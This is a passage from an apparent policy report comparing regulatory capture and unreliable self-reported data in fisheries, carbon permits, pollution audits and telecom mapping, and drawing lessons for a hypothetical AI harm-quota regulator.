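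*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the catch limits ministers set with scientists' advice for 2001 to 2015. On average, ministers allowed 20% more than the scientists advised, or about 470,000 extra tonnes a year. The gap shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. Ministers still exceeded the advice for about seven stocks in ten, but by less each time.

Much of this happens because each country has a fixed share of each stock, based on what its boats caught in the past. A minister can't easily take fish from another country's share, so the simplest way to get more for the boats at home is to raise the total for everybody. John Gummer, a former UK fisheries minister, said that arguments over catch limits were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

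Denmark and the UK gained most in tonnes. Spain and Portugal gained most relative to the scientific advice, with limits 37% above it. Following the advice would also have meant the deepest cuts for them, about a quarter. It would have allowed Finland a slight increase, and Finland's limits were only 10% above the advice. Ministers seem to have departed furthest from the science where following it would have hurt most. It is less clear whether the fleets benefited, because overfishing leaves them fewer fish to catch later.

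Since 2015, how closely catch limits follow scientific advice has depended on who is negotiating. For Atlantic stocks that the EU manages alone, the European Commission (2025) says ministers set 81% of the 2026 limits in line with the advice. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, apply a stricter test to stocks the UK shares with the EU, Norway and others. Only 31 of 79 limits for 2026 passed, down from 36 a year earlier. Some failed even though the limit was low enough, because boats kept catching more than advised. For North Sea cod, ICES advised no catch, but the EU, UK and Norway agreed on 14,034 tonnes, according to CMS's *North Sea cod quota negotiations ignore scientific advice for zero catch* (2025).

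Rivalry between countries can undo a strict limit, as it did for mackerel. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch 71% above what scientists advised. The EU had argued for following the advice and set its own provisional limit to match. By March 2026 it had abandoned that limit and adopted the higher total to put its boats back on equal terms, according to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026).

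The advice itself is also disputed. Researchers at GEOMAR, an ocean research centre in Kiel, argue that it is too generous. Their paper *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) describes "phantom recoveries" in the western Baltic, where ICES repeatedly predicted that stocks would grow, but they didn't. The Commission then often proposed limits above the advice, and ministers approved them or went higher. In some years the quota exceeded the number of fish in the water. The researchers blame national demands for bigger catches at every stage, and want a body as independent as a central bank to set ceilings that politicians can't exceed.

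Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf (2025), in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?*, reply that the models' errors were honest mistakes. Warming and pollution changed the Baltic faster than models built on past data could predict, and ICES has corrected for this kind of error since 2020. Across 63 stocks, its forecasts differed from the following year's estimate by an average of 3%. They also point out that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set western Baltic cod limits below the advised level. They work for a German government institute of the sort that supplies ICES with scientists, so they are defending their own field. An average error of 3% could also hide large errors on a few valuable stocks. But the GEOMAR researchers mainly show that the forecasts were too high, which doesn't establish that anyone wanted them to be.

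The share of overfished stocks in and around the EU's Atlantic waters fell from 67.5% in 2003 to 31% in 2024, according to a European Commission staff paper. Scientists estimate fish stocks from catch reports as well as their own surveys, so fishing boats supply part of the evidence for their own quotas. The paper also warns that false catch reports make these estimates less accurate.

The United States gives the industry a more direct role. Eight regional councils draw up the catch limits for federal waters, and many of their voting members fish for a living or represent people who do. The 1976 law that created the councils called for members with experience of fishing. Since Congress amended the law in 2006, a council can't set a yearly limit above the level its scientific advisers recommend. European ministers have more freedom to exceed scientific advice, even though their system looks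 much less like capture, since the ministers are elected and no fishing company has a vote.

### Poor data, rivalry or capture?

| System | Who set the limit | Who supplied the data | Who gained | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon permits, 2005 to 2007 | National governments, after cuts by the Commission | The companies | Manufacturers, and most plants in Eastern Europe | Poor data, and governments protecting industry |
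| Diesel road tests | The Commission and a committee of member states, over a limit already in law | The Commission cited uncertainty in the tests | Carmakers | Possibly capture |
| EU fishing quotas | National ministers | Fishing boats and government scientists | National fleets, at least for a year or two | National rivalry |

The diesel case comes closest to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The legal limit of 80 milligrams defines the public interest exactly, and the factor of 2.1 measures the shift away from it. Carmakers lobbied for leniency and got it. But proving that the lobbying made the difference would require knowing how committee members would have voted without it. Germany, with its large car industry, might have wanted a loose limit anyway to protect jobs.

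Capture explains the carbon permits less well. Power stations emitted more than all the other plants combined, yet they got fewer permits than they needed, which would be unlikely if governments had given in to industry generally. Governments relied on company figures because records were missing, and the companies' incentive to exaggerate may have skewed the errors in their favour. If companies did exaggerate, as the German banks did, the governments may have been misled rather than captured.

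In fishing, the fixed shares and the mackerel dispute make rivalry the most convincing explanation. But rivalry and capture can work together. A minister may fight for a bigger national catch because fishing associations have lobbied for it, and GEOMAR says that associations did lobby for unsustainable quotas. The negotiations are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much this lobbying mattered. The gap's fall to 7% suggests that if the industry had captured the ministers, its influence over them was weakening.

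### A quota with nothing to start from

An AI harm-accounting body would be in a worse position than the governments of 2004, which knew their national totals. Nobody has a reliable figure for the harm that AI caused last year. If the quota setter tells developers that their quotas will depend on the harm they report, they will have a strong incentive to overstate it. Suppose a developer's models cause 100 units of harm a year, and the law sets each quota at 90% of a baseline. A developer that reports a baseline of 112 gets a quota of about 101 and doesn't have to change anything. It could also report honestly and get a similar result by delaying a new safeguard until after the baseline year.

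This reverses the usual incentive to report too little harm. A developer would want a high count before the quota and a low one afterwards, and changing the counting method in between would help it as much as any change to its models. The quota setter should therefore measure the baseline and later harm in the same way, and preferably take the baseline from data collected before anyone knew about the quota.

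Growth makes it harder to tell whether a quota is loose. Without the carbon market, European emissions would probably have grown by 1% to 2% a year, and that small uncertainty alone put the estimated cut anywhere from 130 to 200 million tonnes. AI use can grow far faster. If developers persuade the quota setter that harm will double from 100 to 200 units, a 10% cut from that forecast gives a quota of 180, which has no effect if harm would have reached only 150 without it.

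The quota setter could correct the number later, but a developer that had reduced harm would then lose part of its quota along with one that had exaggerated its past harm. Ellerman and Buchner make the same objection to adjusting carbon permits afterwards. A short trial with permits that expire, like the EU's, at least stops an early mistake from lasting for years. The quota setter could instead ignore past harm and start from how much harm the public will tolerate. Developers would then gain nothing from an inflated baseline, but politicians would have to argue over a number with no obvious right answer.

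Tests of AI models will be noisy too, and developers will reasonably ask for a margin. The diesel factors suggest responding with more measurements instead of a higher limit. If a single reading is typically off by 20 units, the average of 16 independent readings is typically off by 5. Averaging therefore removes much of the excuse for a factor of 2.1, though it won't correct a test that always reads low.

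How countries divide a quota can also affect how loose it is. If each had a fixed share of a world total, every government with an AI industry could help its own companies by arguing for a higher total, as fisheries ministers do. A country that kept a strict limit while its rivals loosened theirs would face pressure to loosen its own. The EU gave in to the same pressure over mackerel within four months.

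Carpenter and colleagues could calculate the 20% gap because ICES publishes its advice separately from the limits ministers choose. AI has no comparable estimate from outside the negotiations, and without one nobody could later work out how far politicians or developers had loosened an AI quota.

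## Can inspectors paid by polluters be made to report the truth?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers sent a second team to measure pollution at factories that private auditors had just measured. This gave them an outside comparison for the auditors' readings, of the kind that fishing quotas have and AI lacks. They also changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the factories, so the experiment tested a remedy as well as revealing the problem.

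### An audit that cost less than the measurements

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Gujarat's High Court had introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996 because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, just as bond issuers hire and pay rating agencies. The firm had to visit three times a year, sample the plant's air and water pollution, and send the results to the board.

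The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each of its teams could audit only 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify a firm for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly $800 to carry out, so auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board didn't follow them up, but the court refused.

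### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues picked 233 of them at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
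2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

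The colleges never audited plants of this type, so they weren't competing for the auditors' business. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of those plants didn't know this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

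### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met it, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

Readings can cluster just below a limit without anybody lying. Plants may spend only as much on clean-up as they need to comply. Duflo and colleagues also considered whether regulatory capture could have produced a limit that most plants could just about meet. But under either explanation the colleges' readings should have clustered there too, and they didn't. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. They even overstated pollution at some very clean plants, probably because a default figure cost less than a measurement.

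The pattern held for other pollutants. Across all of them, auditors under the old system reported 84% of readings as legal, but only 56% were.

Plants under both the old and new systems knew when an auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so even an honest audit might have shown less pollution than a surprise back-check. With the same advance notice, auditors under the new system reported far more violations. The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell from 29% to about 5%. Some false reporting remained. For chimney dust, 39% of the new system's audit readings were still in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

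Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked under the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. A harm-accounting body might therefore get more accurate reports by changing how it pays verifiers than by searching for more honest ones.

### Did the plants pollute less?

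About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed an audit report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. Water pollution accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

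The overall result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were real, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Many plants were so far over the limit that even a large improvement left them in violation. For one measure of organic waste in water, back-checks at plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

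The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the board set penalties. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it exceeded ten times the limit, so mainly the worst polluters had reason to fear a truthful report. The same reports would probably not have reduced pollution if the board had been captured and punished nobody.

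Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on clean-up equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits. Those figures rest on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show the effect of each change, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

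Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence that back-checks mattered is weaker. Under the old system, audit firms became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, presumably because the firms realised they could be checked again.

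Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Back-checks would do little if plants chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned by the board but paid too little couldn't afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, and if it is right, governments that adopt only the cheapest change may gain little from it.

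The experiment also lasted only two years. Auditors and colleges that meet year after year could start to collude, as Tirole's theory of supervision would predict. But a statewide system might work better than the experiment in one respect. Audit firms in the experiment could still sell lenient reports to plants under the old system, and that market would disappear if the new rules covered every plant.

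### What happened when the whole state adopted it

Gujarat reformed its audit system statewide in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. 3ie (2019), a funder of the original research, also describes random assignment and a predetermined fee as the changes the board adopted. Neither account describes statewide back-checks or bonuses for accuracy, the two parts with some separate evidence behind them.

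India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' readings and those from the board's inspections and automatic monitors. The board could have used its own figures as back-checks. It kept the audit reports secret. Only six of the 26 reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were calculated incorrectly. The national auditor concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

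This shows how a scheme can decay without anyone bribing an auditor. Somebody has to read an honest report and act on it, but in 2018 the state government cut the board's posts from 728 to 505, while the number of permits that the board had granted rose from 21,010 in 2008 to 73,527 in 2020. The mismatches don't show that the false readings came back, because the chapter doesn't give their direction, and the sample included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles.

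India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors, but the rules leave fees to later guidelines and also let firms commission audits themselves. Experts told Mongabay India (*External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025) that the scheme's integrity will depend on how independent the auditors are. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes private audits merely advisory. This would be a particular problem where industry influences the official.

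### Taking the instrument out of local hands

City officials in China had a reason to under-report air pollution to the central government, which was campaigning against it. The central government responded by automating the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after the date of automation. Replacing a monitor doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution on that date has to come from the change in measurement.

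Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's research summary, *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), reports that the estimated change was positive in just over 70% of the 123 cities and statistically significant in 33. If part of the jump came from new machines reading higher than the old ones, nearly every city should have shown an increase. Greenstone and colleagues also found that people searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, so the earlier figures had probably left them less protected than they wanted to be.

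Officials then looked for ways to evade the monitors. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reported that people interfered with nine monitoring stations in seven cities by spraying water in the winter of 2017 to 2018. In Changde, seven people entered a station and two of them sprayed the equipment. A court also jailed Linfen's former head of environmental protection and four others for tampering with monitors and falsifying data, according to *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018).

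Cleaning the air only around the monitor is harder to punish. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to measure pollution where there were no monitors. They found that local governments concentrated their cleanup near automated stations, where pollution fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. The readings were accurate but no longer represented the whole city. KPMG did much the same when it corrected only the audits it knew inspectors would pick.

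Automatic monitors also need somebody to check them. In late 2021, all 422 Gujarat plants in the most polluting industries were supposed to have continuous monitors. *Air pollution due to source emission*, by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, reports that 67 had none and that the board had no procedure for checking whether the other 355 worked properly.

Satellites are harder to tamper with than ground monitors, which can be sprayed with water. China's environment ministry made nearly 40% fewer site visits in 2025 but found problems at a higher rate, and officials credit satellites and AI, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Some of that increase would be expected if inspectors visited only the most suspicious sites, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that less pollution escapes notice.

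China's false readings were mostly local governments deceiving the central government. They would count as capture only if polluting companies had pushed local officials into the deception.

### When an honest count gives the wrong total

California lets polluters meet part of their obligations with offset credits, which represent carbon that somebody else has kept out of the atmosphere. Forest projects supply about 80% of these credits, according to *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*. A forest project earns many of its credits when it starts, for holding more carbon than the regional average.

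Suppose a region contains equal areas of two types of forest. One naturally holds 150 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the other 50, so the average is 100. An owner of the denser type can enrol it, do nothing, and receive credit for the 50 tonnes per hectare above the average. A verifier who measures every tree correctly will approve the claim. The owner of the sparser type has little reason to join, so the errors don't cancel out.

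*Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and Hamman, 2022) compared project records with detailed forest inventories and estimated that the program had issued excess credits for 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a 90% confidence interval from 20.5 to 38.6 million. Polluters could use those credits to justify emissions that no forest had offset.

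A regulator could reasonably defend regional averages because they are easy to apply and a landowner can't change them by adjusting a model, as the German banks did with their risk estimates. A finer formula would need more data and give owners more to dispute. But Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* supports part of the criticism. The organisation's researchers found that the programme had overestimated carbon storage in one ecologically diverse region, and they recommend accounting for geography and tree species. The organisation has long supported pollution markets, so it had little reason to look for this result.

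The over-crediting doesn't establish capture, because landowners could profit from the formula without having had any part in writing it.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

If California had copied Gujarat and sent a second forester to measure the same trees, the two measurements would have agreed, but the credits would still have been wrong. A regulator therefore has to find the source of the error before it pays for a remedy.

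| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier gains from a low reading | Random assignment, a fixed fee, back-checks and pay for accuracy | The limit is too loose, or the regulator ignores the reports |
| Local staff can alter the instrument | Automatic reporting, with checks on the equipment | Firms or officials clean up only where the instruments are |
| The formula counts the wrong thing | A new formula, which outsiders test against separate data | Verifiers or firms misreport what goes into it |

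### What an AI back-check would need

The Gujarat colleges could check an auditor's readings because they measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same methods. The nearest equivalent for AI is to repeat a safety test. A second team would need the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and settings, and the right to run the test unannounced. Developers update their models often, so they would have to keep the tested version available. The second team also should not be hoping to get work from the developer.

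Repeating a test can expose a tester who misreported the result, but it doesn't measure the harm people suffer. The victims of a fraud may live in a dozen countries and never learn that a model wrote the message that fooled them. The developer may argue that the criminal would have succeeded without the model, and no sensor at a data centre can show whether that is true. Checkers would need records that the developer doesn't control, such as fraud claims at banks and surveys of victims. They would also need a written rule for how much of each loss to attribute to AI, because without one, two honest teams could reach very different totals from the same cases.

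Usage logs would help checkers measure some harms, but the samples would have to be very large. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 helps somebody commit fraud. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, checkers would need around 100 cases, which means reading about a million conversations. They could save effort by concentrating on conversations that the developer's filters had flagged, but they would still need a large sample of the rest, since a developer that wanted a low count could use filters that miss many cases. They should also classify each conversation without seeing the developer's own label.

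For rare catastrophes there is no reading to repeat, so a second team can only offer its own estimate of the probability.

Clustering just below the limit would also be a less useful warning sign for AI. Duflo and colleagues had thousands of readings from hundreds of plants, while a few frontier developers might produce a dozen harm estimates a year. If most of those estimates came in at 95 units against a quota of 100, the developers might be inventing numbers, or they might have worked hard to stay just within the quota. Duflo and colleagues needed a second measurement to tell the difference in Gujarat.

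## What does telecom regulation show about company-supplied data and independent regulators?

The colleges in Gujarat checked a factory's reported pollution by measuring it again at the same outlet. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, ran a similar check in 2018 and 2019, when its staff drove nearly 10,000 miles to test whether mobile phones worked where the phone companies said they did. The FCC needed to know because it subsidises service in places that lack it and relies on the companies' own reports to find those places.

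### One home counts as a whole block

Companies that sold fixed broadband, such as cable, told the FCC which census blocks they served. The FCC counted a whole block as served if a company offered service to at least one location in it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. If a rural district had 100 blocks of 50 homes each, and a cable line reached ten homes in every block, the official figure would be 100% coverage, although only 20% of homes could get the service. Every company could report truthfully and the total would still be wrong, as happened with California's forest credits. An AI harm count could fail in the same way if it recorded a fraud campaign as one incident whether it had one victim or 10,000.

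The FCC reported that 64.6% of people on tribal lands had access to fixed broadband. GAO thought this was too high, according to Telecompetitor's *GAO Joins Critics of FCC Broadband Availability Data*.

AT&T also told the FCC that it offered broadband in nearly 3,600 census blocks where it didn't, across parts of 20 states, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T gave FCC false broadband-coverage data in parts of 20 states*. Next TV's *AT&T Misreports High-Speed Broadband Availability* reports that the company disclosed the error itself and blamed another firm's mapping software. The Congressional Research Service's *Broadband Data and Mapping* (2019) says that nobody outside the FCC independently verified what companies reported.

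### What the drive tests found

Mobile coverage is harder to report because a signal fades gradually and varies from minute to minute. The FCC planned to spend $4.5 billion through its Mobility Fund Phase II on rural areas that had no unsubsidised 4G service. It had let each company choose its own assumptions for the existing maps, so in 2017 it ordered a new, standardised set. Each company had to map the area where its computer model predicted a download speed of at least 5 megabits per second, with a probability of 80% at the edge of a transmitter's range, equivalent to 92% across the whole area. Small carriers, local governments and tribes could then challenge the maps with their own speed tests.

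Rural carriers soon complained that the large companies' maps showed service where phones had none. The FCC's *Mobility Fund Phase II Coverage Maps Investigation Staff Report* (2019) reports that FCC field agents tested three companies' networks on routes in 12 states. They ran 24,649 tests from moving cars, and only 62.3% reached the required speed. In areas the companies claimed to cover, 38% of tests on U.S. Cellular's network found no 4G signal, compared with 21.3% on T-Mobile's and 16.2% on Verizon's.

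Verizon objected that its map showed coverage for a stationary phone outdoors, and that a moving car weakens the signal. But the agents had also stopped at 42 places and tested outside the car. Only 20 of those places reached the required speed at least 80% of the time, and eight never reached it.

The challengers' results were far worse than the FCC's:

| Company | Success rate the map implied | FCC staff drive tests | Challengers' tests |
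|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 92% | 64.3% | 12.4% |
| T-Mobile | 92% | 63.2% | 4.3% |
| U.S. Cellular | 92% | 45.0% | 12.6% |

Challengers had to submit all their tests, including the successful ones, but they could choose which roads to drive. Many of them wanted the area to qualify for a subsidy, so they had reason to pick roads where they expected phones to fail. The FCC staff chose their routes partly based on the complaints, so their figures probably also make the national maps look worse than they were.

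A harm-accounting body could expect a similar spread. If a developer reports low harm and its critics report ten times as much, averaging the two doesn't give a sensible estimate. The body needs a measurement by people who gain nothing from either answer, and it should pick its samples at random instead of choosing them based on complaints.

### Why nobody paid a fine

The FCC staff concluded that enforcement action wasn't warranted, and their explanation is useful for anyone writing a reporting rule. A phone receiving data must also send data back to confirm what has arrived, so a map that ignores this return link can show coverage where a download would fail. The FCC set no figure for the return link, but told companies to handle anything its rules left unspecified as they would in their normal course of business.

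Verizon left out the return link and, when the FCC subpoenaed it, argued that the rules hadn't allowed it to include one. FCC staff rejected this argument but couldn't show that the omission had made a significant difference to the map. An FCC official said the investigation had found no clear violation of a specific rule, according to IEEE ComSoc's *FCC*. The official added that the companies had used industry-standard models, which didn't match the results of tests on the ground. U.S. Cellular said it had warned the FCC that the agency's instructions would overstate coverage.

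The FCC cancelled the fund, announced a $9 billion replacement for 5G, and planned to remind companies of the penalties for exaggeration, according to *FCC investigation finds Verizon and T-Mobile exaggerated coverage maps* on the union website Speed Matters. The FCC paid no subsidies based on the bad maps, but places that lacked service had to wait for the next programme.

The companies seem to have been able to produce more accurate maps. Under the standardised rules, AT&T's 4G map shrank by 19% compared with its earlier filing, while Verizon's grew by 1%. FCC engineers thought AT&T's new map looked more realistic and asked why other companies hadn't done the same. But T-Mobile's map also shrank by 19%, and its network still failed more than a third of the FCC's tests.

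AI developers would have much more room for interpretation than phone companies did. If the rules didn't mention modified copies of a model, its developer could leave out the harm those copies did and file a low estimate without breaking them. The FCC staff recommended fixing more of the assumptions in advance, collecting the inputs to each phone company's model, and making companies submit real test results with their predictions. All three would suit a harm quota, though requiring test results would work only for harms that somebody can observe.

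### Finer maps from the same companies

The FCC had hoped that challenges would correct the first mobile maps. Twenty-one challengers submitted 20.8 million speed tests, with enough failed tests to provisionally win 36% of the one-kilometre squares into which the FCC had divided the disputed areas. The FCC suspended the challenge process before the phone companies had to respond. Its staff then recommended ending the process because they had designed it to settle disputes at the margins of generally reliable maps. They also warned that detailed challenges take a lot of time and money and may not improve the maps much.

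For fixed broadband, the FCC decided in 2019 to replace lists of census blocks with maps of where companies offer service. A 2020 law, the Broadband DATA Act, then required the agency to build a database of individual locations. This removes the largest error in the old counting rule, since one connected home no longer makes its neighbours count as served.

The companies still report where they offer service, however. In 2025 the FCC counted 19.6 million Americans without access to a connection of 100 megabits per second down and 20 up. BroadbandNow's *FCC Broadband Overreporting by State* puts the number at 26 million, a third higher, based on checks of individual addresses. BroadbandNow is a commercial comparison site with its own method, so its figure isn't a neutral check. But the gap suggests that company data still needs to be verified even when the unit of measurement is finer.

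### Independence from whom?

Accurate data won't help much if the government wants a particular answer from its regulator. In the late 1990s many European governments regulated the old national telephone company while owning some or all of it. New companies had to pay the national company to complete calls to its customers, and the regulator made the final decision on the price. A high price protected the value of the government's shares.

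*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) compared these prices in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. It scored each regulator on 12 formal safeguards of its independence, such as fixed terms for its members, enough staff, and funding that the government didn't control. The average price was 1.07 eurocents a minute. Where the regulator had average independence, a fully state-owned company received 0.38 to 0.46 eurocents more than a fully private one, depending on the statistical method. Each extra safeguard reduced that advantage by 0.20 to 0.34 eurocents, so one or two more would roughly cancel it.

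The study covers few countries, and neither the prices nor the safeguards changed every year, so its 101 observations contain less information than 101 independent ones would. The main results still held, though more weakly, when Edwards and Waverman used only the first and last years. A harder problem is that some other national trait may have produced both strong safeguards and low prices. They tried to correct for this by sorting the observations into three groups by independence score and using the group to predict the score. This correction is fairly weak, because a hidden trait that raised a country's score could also have moved it into a higher group. Formal rules also miss part of what makes a regulator independent. Britain scored only moderately, although most experts considered its regulator the benchmark for the EU.

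Where the government had sold all its shares, formal independence made no detectable difference to the price. The safeguards in the study protect a regulator from ministers, and they might do little against a company that supplies the regulator's data. An AI harm-accounting body would need these safeguards most if the government owned part of a developer or depended on one for defence. Otherwise, its independence from the developers would probably matter more.

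### Campaign money and the price of a phone line

US states offer a more direct test of industry influence. A 1996 law let new telephone companies rent the old companies' copper lines to homes and offices, at a price that state regulators could set. The law required the price to reflect costs, but at the end of 2002 renting a line cost $7.70 a month in Manhattan and $12.14 in Houston. The old companies wanted high prices and the new ones wanted low prices, and both gave money to state legislators, who have some control over the regulators.

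In *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, De Figueiredo and Edwards (2005) matched these prices with more than 53,000 campaign contributions, worth over $22 million, across 48 states and three election cycles. When the new companies' share of contributions rose by ten percentage points, the price of a line in the densest areas fell by about 4% of its average.

That result comes from comparing each state with itself over time. A simpler comparison that pooled all the states found no effect. The first method is preferable because states differ in many ways that nobody can measure, but three elections per state is little data. Prices might also affect contributions, since a company that profits from a favourable price has more money to give. De Figueiredo and Edwards used statistical corrections for this. They also calculated that, to account for the whole result, hidden factors would have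 to explain more than five times as much of the variation in contributions as the measured factors did, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Research on corporate donations in general has found much less. The Cato Institute's *Quid Pro Quo* summarises a study in which companies, on average, didn't benefit when a candidate they had funded won. Both findings could be right, because a single price that a state regulator sets with little public attention may be easier to influence than a company's overall fortunes. Defining a unit of AI harm would be a similarly obscure decision with a lot of money at stake.

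Money also came from both sides in the telephone case, because customers who wanted cheaper service happened to have corporate allies that could afford to donate. People harmed by AI might have banks or insurers as allies on some issues, but on others nobody would donate to support a stricter count of the harm.

### Politicians in the boardroom

In *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry*, Faccio and Zingales (2018) looked for political influence across 148 countries, using a United Nations agency's scores of how far each country's telecom rules promote competition. They searched the biographies of 6,121 executives, directors and other senior staff at 410 mobile companies for people who had been ministers or legislators, or had worked for them in government. Countries whose companies had more of these connections tended to have rules that did less to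 promote competition.

In countries that let people keep their number when they changed phone company, the two largest companies had a combined market share four percentage points lower, and a typical mobile data plan cost $10 a month less. Faccio and Zingales found no evidence that rules favouring competition reduced investment or service quality, although phone companies often warn that they will.

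It is less clear that companies' political connections caused the rules. Faccio and Zingales measured each country's connections only once, in 2015, so they couldn't check whether the rules changed after a politician joined a company. Companies may also hire politicians because the rules already make political help valuable. The published version of *Political Determinants of Competition in the Mobile Telecommunication Industry* reports that the link between connections and rules remains after allowing for corruption and for fixed differences between countries. This eliminates some other explanations, but companies might still hire more politicians when they expect a favourable government.

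A developer that hires former ministers could influence the people who appoint the verifier and set its budget. This differs from the usual worry about the revolving door, which is that a verifier will go easy on a future employer, and a rule that covered only the verifier's own staff would not address it.

### A limit from 1996

The FCC also sets a limit on harm by capping people's exposure to the radio-frequency energy that phones and transmitters emit. It set the limits in 1996 and has left them unchanged. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), a US appeals court faulted the agency's reasoning for keeping them. The court didn't find that exposure within the limits harms anyone or that the industry had captured the FCC.

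Leaving the 1996 limits alone is the right decision if nothing important has been learned since, but if evidence of harm has accumulated, they have become too loose without anyone voting to relax them. Outsiders can tell which is the case only if the agency explains how it weighed the new evidence, so failing to explain is a serious fault even if the limits turn out to be correct.

An industry that likes an old limit may only need to keep the regulator from reconsidering it, which leaves less evidence than a campaign to change it. This would be especially dangerous for an AI quota, because a limit written for one generation of models could be out of date within a year. A legislature could require the quota setter to justify its number again on a fixed schedule, and let outside groups challenge the justification in court. The European cities that sued over diesel limits lost because they had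 no standing, whereas the American challengers at least got a ruling on the agency's reasons. But a court that finds the reasons inadequate will normally ask for a better explanation, and the agency may provide one and keep the same limit.

### Has the industry captured the FCC?

Someone who thinks the wireless industry captured the FCC could point to the lack of fines, the unchanged exposure limits, and the industry's part in writing the mapping rules. The FCC based those rules largely on a proposal from CTIA, the industry's trade association, and the largest mobile companies supported them.

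The proposal fits poorly with the idea that the large companies wanted to exaggerate their coverage. Their trade association, CTIA, had suggested a higher probability of reaching the required speed than the 80% that the FCC adopted, which would have reduced the coverage shown on the companies' maps. The FCC chose the lower figure because it didn't want to subsidise areas that already had good service.

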